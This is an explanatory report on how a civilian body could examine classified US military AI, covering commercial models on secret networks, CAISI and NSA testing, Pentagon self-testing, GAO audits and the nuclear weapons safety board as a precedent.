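# Civilian technical oversight of classified military AI development

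## What civilian oversight of secret military AI would involve

Civilian technical oversight of classified military AI means that a government body outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies examines the AI systems they keep secret. The oversight body inspects or evaluates these systems but has no command authority. It deals with a programme office, the military or intelligence unit that owns the system and decides on its use. Most of these systems are built around model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. The oversight body's main tool is evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do, how often it fails and how it behaves.

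Civilian regulators of dangerous technologies such as nuclear power usually hold licensing power, which means that nobody may begin the activity without their approval, and they can suspend or withdraw that approval later. No US civilian agency holds this power over military AI, so the practical question is how much a civilian body can achieve without it.

The US government already uses commercial AI in its classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Wider agreements for classified networks followed in May 2026. Public accounts differ even on the number of companies involved, which is seven in Associated Press'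 *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) and eight in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

### Three kinds of programme

The best-documented arrangement is a commercial model running on a classified network. The developer trains the model on its own premises, and a copy then runs on computers approved for secret work. Analysts give that copy secret files to read, often through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool fetches documents relevant to a question and the model reads them without necessarily storing them. This method also lets an agency restrict each analyst to the files their job requires, according to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform that the software company Palantir operates. Analysts called up satellite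 images and drone footage in Maven and fed them to large language models, which helped to identify targets and drafted summaries for the chain of command, according to BBC reporting relayed in Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*.

A developer that supplies a model for a national security system keeps the original weights but may be unable to monitor the deployed copy. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its technology once it is inside such a system. Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company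 told a second court that it has no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon can test models before deployment.

OpenAI says it negotiated a different arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates and with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company claims that this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. It did not state who holds the weights. An oversight body that relied on developers for evidence would therefore get very different amounts of it from two companies selling a similar product to the same customer.

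In these deployments, the programme office keeps the mission data and any test results from its own missions, while the developer has the results of its general safety tests. Under the contracts that The Intercept obtained, however, companies may receive military benchmark datasets and must give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet that such self-reporting is a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. Testing the ordinary commercial version from outside would not be enough, because it behaves differently from the government version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals when it used commercial Claude, which the court attributed to the agency's not having the tailored government model.

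A commercial model trained further on classified data would be harder to oversee. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review*, citing one unnamed defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies such as OpenAI and xAI could do this training. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon would first test how well models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. A copy of the model would then go into an accredited data centre to be trained on the secret data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. These reports describe plans and do not establish that training has begun.

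Further training on surveillance reports or battlefield assessments would change the security problem, because the model's weights would retain traces of them. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a concern from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that staff could extract information above their clearance if the whole department shares one model. An outside tester could do the same, so anyone free to question the model at will might need clearance for everything it was trained on.

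It is unclear from public accounts of the plan who would keep the resulting weights. The trained copy derives from a model the developer owns and data the Pentagon owns. A proposed rule from the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's civilian buying, would give the government broad ownership of customisations and modifications, according to Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*. If adopted, the rule would bind only purchases that include it. Whoever owns the trained copy, it would presumably have to stay in the secure environment, as would any test results that revealed its contents.

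Outsiders can learn least about systems built for the military from the start. The closest public example is the computer-vision software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity, though its origins are only partly public. The programme office normally controls the data and test records for such systems. Either the office or its contractor holds the weights, and the contract's "data rights" clauses, which set out what the government may do with software it has paid for, determine which of them may copy, alter or disclose the weights. There is no commercial version for a civilian laboratory to examine, so an oversight body has to get any material it needs from the programme office or the contractor.

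### Who may know

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure could do. The United States uses three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is a finding that a person is fit to see material up to a given level. To see a particular file, the person must also have a "need-to-know", meaning that someone who controls the information has judged that the person's official work requires it. A special access programme also has a list of names, and anyone not on it is denied access, whatever their clearance.

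Vetting and need-to-know rules can each stop an oversight body. Vetting can be slow. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, which a company needs before it can support classified projects, took 18 months. A civilian agency would follow a different route, but its engineers would still need vetting. Need-to-know is the more difficult obstacle because the people who decide whether an inspector needs to see a file may be the people being inspected. A right of access, which is a legal duty to give the oversight body access to sites, staff and information, addresses this problem by establishing the need in advance.

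A secrecy marking is also weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because an oversight body will find it on both real secrets and information classified by mistake. According to ExecutiveGov, the Air Force told industry in August 2026 that hundreds of officials can make the initial decision to classify information, that they rely on outdated programs, and that error rates are high and overclassification is frequent. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI-aided classification tools that October.

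Secrecy also removes checks that arise in civilian life without anyone organising them. When a commercial chatbot fails, users complain, researchers reproduce the fault, journalists write about it and injured people sue. Very little of that happens on a classified network. The Intercept had to go to court to obtain its contracts, and many of the 400-odd pages were heavily redacted. The government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. Another document described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon say the text was a rejected draft. They may well be right, but outsiders could not compare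 it with the final version, which was not available to them.

Suppliers can know almost as little about how the military uses their tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when asked that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

### The double black box

The best-known name for this problem comes from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. Before it was published, she argued in Just Security that national security decisions were already a black box before AI, because classification hides them, Congress has few staff and limited expertise, and judges largely defer to the executive. Many AI systems are black boxes in another sense, because users and even programmers generally cannot see why the system reached a given output. When a secret programme uses such a system,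 even the insiders who can see a decision cannot fully explain it.

Deeks argues that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning people, and that AI makes each ordinary task of oversight harder. A government lawyer who must judge whether an operation is lawful may be unable to trace the data behind a recommendation, particularly when a contractor trained the system. A legislator may not learn that AI contributed to a failure, and so may not know which failures to investigate.

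She proposes that Congress pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action. It would include reporting duties, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and a joint committee with permanent expert staff. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, accepts the diagnosis but questions whether these remedies would work. A covert action is a discrete event that someone can report, but an AI system supporting battlefield command may run all day, so Congress would have to define which of its decisions or incidents must be reported. It is unclear whether members and their staff could understand the technical material if they had it. Patel also expects that the military's public explanations could be boilerplate.

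Deeks counts technology companies among the possible substitutes for the usual checks, but Patel thought it hard to see how they would constrain the government. Later events support her view. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and changed suppliers. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The California court had ruled largely in Anthropic's favour two weeks earlier, and a second case was still pending in Washington. But the court also confirmed that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors, which means it can avoid a supplier's conditions by changing suppliers.

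Patel puts more weight on another of Deeks's suggestions, an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That board sits within the executive branch but is independent and sees classified information. Patel warns that a board covering national security AI would need a much wider mission and far more resources.

The metaphor combines two kinds of opacity that need different remedies. Clearance and a right of access can overcome secrecy, but they do not explain the model's inner workings, which its owners may not understand either. An examiner can still learn a good deal about an opaque system by giving it many inputs and counting its errors, much as a laboratory can establish how often a drug fails without fully knowing how it works. Most of Deeks's remedies, as Patel lays them out, are duties to disclose information. If the programme office does not understand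 its own model, it cannot disclose what overseers need to know, and somebody has to run tests.

### Six powers and one invented case

"Oversight" can mean any of six powers: to be informed, to enter sites, to test, to recommend, to publish and to forbid. In practice, a body may have some of these powers without the others. CAISI, the civilian AI testing body in the Commerce Department, can test a model that a company hands over, but it has no right to enter a military site. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can enter nuclear weapons sites and make recommendations, but it has no licensing power.

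In a hypothetical case, a programme office is eight weeks from fielding a targeting-support model. The model scans drone footage for mobile missile launchers and flags them to an analyst, who passes some of the flags to a commander. The office reports that the model is 98 per cent accurate.

An oversight body whose only power is to be informed receives a notice giving the model's purpose, its fielding date and the 98 per cent figure. It can ask what the figure means but cannot check the answer.

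When the oversight body has the power to enter, its inspectors read the test records. The office ran the model on images of 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 were launchers. The model found 45 of the launchers and wrongly flagged 199 of the other 9,950 vehicles, or 2 per cent. The reported accuracy figure is correct, since 9,796 of the 10,000 judgements were right, but only 45 of the 244 vehicles the model flagged were launchers, fewer than one in five. The inspectors also notice that all the footage came from one desert in summer, and that the analysts on shift approve most flags within seconds.

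The oversight body now suspects that the model will do worse elsewhere, and it needs the power to run tests to find out. It assembles footage of another 10,000 vehicles from a snowy region, again including 50 launchers, and runs the model on it inside the secure facility. The model finds 30 of the launchers and raises 597 false alarms, so about one in 21 of the vehicles it flags is a launcher. Overall accuracy has fallen only to 94 per cent, so someone who saw only that figure would hardly notice the decline.

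With the power to recommend, the body can ask the office to act on the finding. It might advise the office to field the model only in terrain like that of the original test, or to have a second analyst check every flag. If the law requires the office to answer in writing by a set date, there will be a record of any refusal and the official who made it. Without that requirement, the office can ignore the advice.

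Publishing some of its findings would let the oversight body involve people who lack access to the classified work. The body could not name the model or describe the footage, but it might state that it tested a decision-support system, found an error rate well above the reported one in some conditions, and recommended a limit that was refused. A legislator could then ask for the classified version. This safeguard is weak if the programme office decides what is secret, because the office can then remove everything useful from the statement.

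A civilian body could stop the military from fielding the model only if it had the power to forbid it. The military would then have to keep the model off the network until the body approved it, and remove it if later tests went badly. The argument against giving a civilian body this power is that commanders answer for the conduct of a war, and an agency that can withhold their equipment shares their command without sharing their responsibility. Washington looks unlikely to grant such a power. According to Anthropic's undisputed account of a February 2026 meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department.

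In the invented case, a body with the first five powers would know more about the model than its owners did, and would have reported what it knew in writing. The office could still deploy the model on the planned day. Only the consequences of a recorded refusal would hold it back, and those depend on who reads the record and whether they control the office's money or its commander's career.

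## What a civilian body may demand now, and who tests military AI

No US statute gives a civilian agency outside the Pentagon a general right to test military AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can demand Pentagon records, but its auditors mostly read documents and question officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs models, but only those that companies choose to hand over. The Pentagon tests its own systems, and since 2025 its leaders have cut the staff and loosened the rules for that work. Anyone setting up an outside review has to start with the law, because the general rules on government computers and AI exclude nearly everything the review would examine.

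### Where the civilian rules stop

Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines a national security system, which most civilian computer rules exclude. An information system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work for national security, the command and control of forces, or "equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system". Systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions also qualify, as do systems that handle classified information and are protected at all times. The definition applies whether the agency or a contractor operates the system. The launcher-spotting model in the invented case would qualify on several of these grounds.

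The statutory text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, exempts "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exemption applies only to systems that would otherwise count as critical to a mission, so a logistics model holding classified convoy routes would still be a national security system because the routes are classified.

The White House Office of Management and Budget uses this category in its AI rules. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects and monitor it in use. The memorandum and its companion on buying AI, M-25-22, do not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. A Pentagon tool for sorting job applications could still fall under the rules, but the Pentagon would check its own compliance, and its chief AI officer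 could waive the required practices. Neither memorandum gives outside testers access.

Section 3557 of the same title, as given in Counsel Stack's *National security systems*, also makes the head of each agency that operates or controls a national security system responsible for ensuring that it is protected in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, writes security standards for other federal computers, but its governing statute excludes national security systems from that role. CAISI is part of NIST, so it cannot use NIST's standard-setting role to gain access to a classified programme.

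These exclusions apply to an information system and its use, not to model weights. A commercial model running on a classified network is part of a national security system, but an identical copy on the developer's own servers is not. The exclusions therefore don't prevent a civilian body from studying the commercial model, although the government's version may behave differently.

European law draws the line in a similar place. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor is involved. The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. According to recital 24, which explains the article, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act. A military system later used for policing or humanitarian work also comes within it, and whoever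 uses it that way must bring it into compliance.

The Act may reach further into dual-use AI through its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The military exemption in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, whereas these rules bind companies that put models on the EU market. Article 92 lets the European Commission, a civilian body, evaluate such a model in some circumstances and request access to it, including its source code. No US agency has an equivalent right. The right covers the model the company sells in Europe, but probably not a copy that a defence ministry has adapted and uses only for military work.

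The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence but lets states choose whether to apply it to national security. Article 3(4) provides that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to its national security activities, on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law and respects its democratic institutions. A government could choose to apply the treaty to an intelligence agency's system, and police use of a dual-use model may be covered even without such a choice. The treaty leaves each state to arrange its own oversight and has no inspectors.

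### CAISI tests what companies hand over

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a civilian laboratory for advanced AI. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

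Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, because testers can learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where an expert could, for example, check a model's answer about a weapon against secret facts without revealing them to the developer.

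Classified testing of this sort is different from testing classified military systems. NIST describes CAISI's task as testing and research on "commercial AI systems", and its agreements are with companies. The announcement does not give CAISI authority to examine a model that the Pentagon has adapted or built.

CAISI also convenes TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce of experts from civilian, military and security agencies. Through it, evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests and give feedback. Military experts thus help a civilian agency examine companies' products, but that agency's engineers get no matching access to military programmes.

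CAISI's results could still help someone test a military system. If CAISI has measured how well a commercial model finds software flaws, an evaluator of the Pentagon's copy can check whether that ability has changed. CAISI would have no such baseline for a model built for the military from the start, such as one that analyzes drone footage. CAISI also has some experience working for other agencies. NIST lists a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation. The Pentagon would have to consent to a similar arrangement.

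Public accountability under these agreements is weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

CAISI also has little protection from the administration above it. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August about its leadership. Collin Burns lost the top post four days after starting in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. An agency that can lose its director this easily would find it hard to insist on an unwelcome finding about a weapons programme.

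### The National Security Agency's role under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump moved part of the government's model testing towards the military. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets. The order assigns the NSA's tasks to the Secretary of War, acting through the agency's director.

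The order sets up a classified benchmarking process, in which the government scores models on a secret set of tasks. The tasks measure advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury and Homeland Security departments share the work of designing the process. Commerce is consulted through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

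Developers can then take part in a voluntary framework. A company may ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

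Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can decline to hand over access but cannot decline the designation. The NSA makes that designation through a classified test that the developer may be unable to see or contest.

Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models, so officials cannot cite this part of the order as authority for a licensing scheme. The disclaimer does not prevent Congress from creating one by statute, nor does it cover the Pentagon's decision to field a model it already has.

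The larger limitation for military AI is that the benchmarks test whether a company's model would be dangerous in the hands of hackers. The launcher-spotting model could fail badly in snow and still be nowhere near the threshold. Three days later, Trump issued a separate directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, for AI that the security agencies adopt themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs those agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that adopted systems are reliable, robust and controllable. The agencies using the AI are thus responsible for ensuring that it is safe to use.

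Even without a licensing law, the government has also put pressure on developers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (Michelle De Mooy, 2026), written while officials were finishing the framework, describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy thought the process worked because the government applied pressure and the companies calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. She wrote that the White House intended to keep the finished framework secret.

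De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it long did for exports of encryption and computing hardware. Published thresholds would help developers predict their obligations, but would do little to help an oversight body enter a programme office, because both the pressure and the proposed safeguards concern the government's dealings with its suppliers.

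An executive order is also a weak basis for oversight. Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and Order 14409 expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. An oversight body that relied on a similar order for its access could lose that access just as quickly.

### Did the administration stop CAISI from publishing?

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week after the order that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The *Journal* cited unnamed sources. Later accounts have exaggerated the claim into an order to stop publishing altogether.

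The available official documents do not confirm that version. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI continue its work and, as far as possible, publish it. His letter refers to "reports" of the instruction and cites the *Journal*. Khanna later asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports, also relying on press accounts. Neither letter cites an actual order, so they show that two members of Congress took the press accounts seriously but add no independent evidence that the instruction existed.

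CAISI published further findings that summer. Its website carried an assessment, completed on 8 July, that judged the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 similar to those of an Anthropic model released in February. Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. These publications are hard to reconcile with a complete and lasting ban, but they would fit a pause that applied only to American models or that officials lifted within weeks.

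Khanna also complains, more narrowly, that CAISI stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these subjects and publish "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials. A body that needs to publish against its superiors' wishes would want a firmer duty to publish, with a deadline.

### How the Pentagon checks itself

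The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development begins and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

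This scheme is poorly suited to decision-support software. The senior review mainly concerns weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. In the invented case, an analyst still decides on each flag, so the programme office could reasonably conclude that the model needs no senior review, even if the analyst decides hastily.

Congress has given stronger powers to another internal checker, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office it created in 1983. The director's staff judge whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The President appoints the director, who must be a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director has a statutory right to the Pentagon records and data needed for the job, and a major weapons programme cannot normally go into full production until operational testing is complete. The director therefore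 has much of what an outside evaluator would want, but works for the Secretary of Defense.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The statute remained in force, but the office had fewer people to use it. The statute's strongest requirement also excludes much AI, because software that the Pentagon buys through its dedicated software pathway does not count as a major weapons programme, however much it costs.

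The January 2026 AI strategy, a memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026), put further pressure on testing. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises contractors, reports in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that vendors must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and that this will be a primary criterion in future purchases. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office must also set measures of deployment speed for the strategy's main projects, with monthly reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

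The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that the department should eliminate. Hegseth said that the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Read plainly, this means the board could waive a test required only by a Pentagon directive, but not one required by statute. It could also waive a requirement to give an oversight body access if that requirement rests only on departmental policy.

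The reporting lines add to the problem. The chief digital and AI office used to report to the Deputy Secretary, but since August 2025 it has been under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The same under secretary receives the monthly figures on speed, oversees the staff responsible for careful use of AI, and supervises the barrier-removal team, which has authority to waive rules that slow AI down. The under secretary could still insist on good tests, but has strong reasons to prefer quick ones.

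Congress has added to the Pentagon's internal oversight. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes provisions in both armed services committees' versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 that would create cross-functional teams to oversee and assess models. The act that Trump signed in December 2025 kept such a team within the Pentagon. The White House accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 does include outside auditors, Associated Press reported. But the accord is voluntary and concerns the companies' own controls, so it does not give a civilian agency access to military programmes.

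### What congressional auditors found

GAO is the main civilian institution that can examine these checks from outside. Under section 716 of title 31 of the US Code, federal agencies must give its head, the Comptroller General, the information he requires about their activities, and he can inspect their records. This right of access has limits, particularly for foreign intelligence, where the President can prevent GAO from going to court to enforce a request. GAO's October 2026 report on military AI gives some idea of what it can uncover with this access but without technical tests.

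GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, looked at how the Pentagon applies its principles for "Responsible AI". The department reported 378 AI use cases, or specific situations in which it employs AI, as of February 2026. GAO surveyed ten components, such as military services and defence agencies, about one selected use case each. These ten cases make up less than 3 per cent of the total and were not a random sample, so the answers can show that a problem exists but not how common it is across the department.

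Six of the ten respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a National Public Radio story. That may be reassuring, since a team has to look for risks to find any. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which is more troubling. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage, so part of this uncertainty may be because nobody had decided yet.

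Another four respondents said their systems' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, which include oversight, verification and monitoring, according to KJZZ. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports more specifically that the four said no requirements for their case matched the tenets. Both accounts concern what the teams had written into their requirements, and do not establish that the four systems were unsafe. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, which Czyz described as guidance in a memo and not a formal department instruction.

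GAO's findings about staffing and planning are stronger because they do not depend on the small survey. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

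The division also runs a working council where the department's components are supposed to settle shared problems. It stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that four components told GAO they had problems during the gap that joint discussion could have eased. GAO recommended addressing the staff shortage and writing a charter for the council that sets out its members' duties and a meeting schedule.

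The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Its earlier record is a stronger reason to doubt that it will. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that delays in issuing key documents had left the AI office's role unclear to the rest of the department. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on earlier GAO recommendations, one of which also concerns who is responsible for what.

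GAO used its right of access to obtain facts the Pentagon had little reason to publicize, including the vacant posts and the council's long silence. But its survey could record only what officials knew and were willing to report. If none of the ten teams had tried its model on unfamiliar terrain, the survey could not show how often the models would fail there. Finding that out requires people who can run the systems, and the law does not currently give GAO or CAISI that role.

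### The objection from military command

Opponents can object to evaluation, as they can to a civilian veto, on the grounds that it separates command from responsibility. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and an outside examiner might delay useful equipment or undermine soldiers' trust in it. Even a request for documents takes experts away from their work, and every additional person who knows a system's weaknesses could leak them.

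American courts have given considerable weight to arguments of this kind. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), the Supreme Court refused to let judges supervise the training and weapons of the Ohio National Guard. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which is closer to the present question, the Court held that a civilian personnel board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a worker a security clearance.

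In *Egan*, the Court relied partly on the fact that Congress had not specifically provided for such a review. The Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces, and Congress used its authority over the military to create the operational test office. *Egan* is therefore a strong argument against a civilian agency that claims access under a general scientific mandate, but a much weaker one against a statute that names the agency, states what it may see and leaves the decision to field a weapon with the military.

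Hegseth's practical version of the argument is about speed. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". Under the Pentagon's target, an evaluator who starts the day a commercial model comes out has 30 days to test it, write the report and get an answer. That is tight if testing requires new footage, cleared staff and a secure room. CAISI's access to unreleased models could save time on general tests, but someone would still have to test the model for its military task.

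However, an evaluator without licensing power cannot impose a delay. Testing would still take up the time of the people who help with it, which Congress could limit by setting deadlines and paying for extra staff.

Written advice can still put pressure on a commander. An officer who ignores a warning and then kills civilians by mistake will have to explain that decision, so a cautious officer may treat advice almost as an order. Supporters of outside review should admit that this gives reviewers some influence over command. But the officer would be responsible for the strike even if nobody had measured the error rate. In the hypothetical case, a commander who trusted the office's accuracy figure would not know how badly the model performed in snow.

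Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that meaningful human control requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, gained through development, rigorous testing and training. On that view, independent testing helps commanders exercise control. The argument is strongest before fielding, when there is time to change the system or restrict its use. It gives much less support to inspectors questioning operators during a battle. A statute could keep inspectors out of live operations but require a test afterwards of any model the military fielded in an emergency.

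## Advice backed by a right of access: the US nuclear weapons safety board

In 1988 Congress passed a law of roughly this kind for the plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. It created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a civilian agency whose engineers can enter secret weapons sites, question staff and read records, but cannot license anything or order work to stop. The Board is the closest American precedent for civilian examination of classified military AI. The department it oversees mostly cooperated for about three decades, but in the first half of 2026 it explicitly refused eight of the Board's requests.

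The Department of Energy owns the weapons sites and, by statute, also regulates their nuclear safety, as DNFSB (2025) noted in a July letter to the Energy Secretary. Cold War urgency had put weapons production ahead of safety. Accidents at civilian reactors, above all Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, led lawmakers to question whether the department could police itself, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Congress put the Board outside the department, GAO suggests, because an internal overseer might trade off safety against output. The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering faces much the same conflict over AI.

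### How the Board works

The Board's statute, which begins at section 2286 of title 42 of the US Code, provides for five members, whom the President appoints from civilian life with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A staff of about 110, roughly two-thirds of them in technical posts, covers about 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites and write weekly reports. Engineers write monthly reports on the other five.

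The central provision requires the Energy Secretary and the contractors who run the sites to cooperate fully and give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to any sites, staff and records that it "considers necessary to carry out its responsibilities". The Board therefore decides what it needs to see. The Secretary may turn away a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for their duties. Twice a year the Board must tell Congress which of its written requests the Secretary has denied.

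The Board oversees only defence nuclear facilities, which excludes the Navy's reactor programme and any building on a weapons site that does no nuclear defence work. The statute also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, although the Board may obtain any weapons information it needs for its work. Its engineers can therefore ask whether a ceiling might fall on a warhead during assembly, but they do not review the warhead's design.

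Most of the Board's influence is informal. Its staff raise a problem with the site, and the site often fixes it. If that fails, the Board can write to the department and attach a "reporting requirement", a demand for a written report or a briefing by a set date. In fiscal year 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems, and 10 included such a demand. It can also hold public hearings and open investigations, with power to subpoena witnesses.

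The Board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation. The Board publishes it for comment, and the Secretary must accept or reject it in writing. If the Secretary accepts it, the department must write a plan and carry it out. If the Secretary rejects it, he must report the rejection to the relevant committees of Congress. The whole process is on the public record, but the Secretary can lawfully reject every recommendation.

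### What became of three recommendations

A Secretary can also accept advice and then not act on it, as happened with Recommendation 2020-1, on nuclear safety requirements. The Board had found that the department's regulations and standards were too unclear to ensure consistent protection for workers and the public. The department responded with an implementation plan whose main item was a new rule, Order 421.1, on the "safety basis", the documents that set out a facility's hazards and the controls on them. Experts from industry, the department and the Board helped draft the order.

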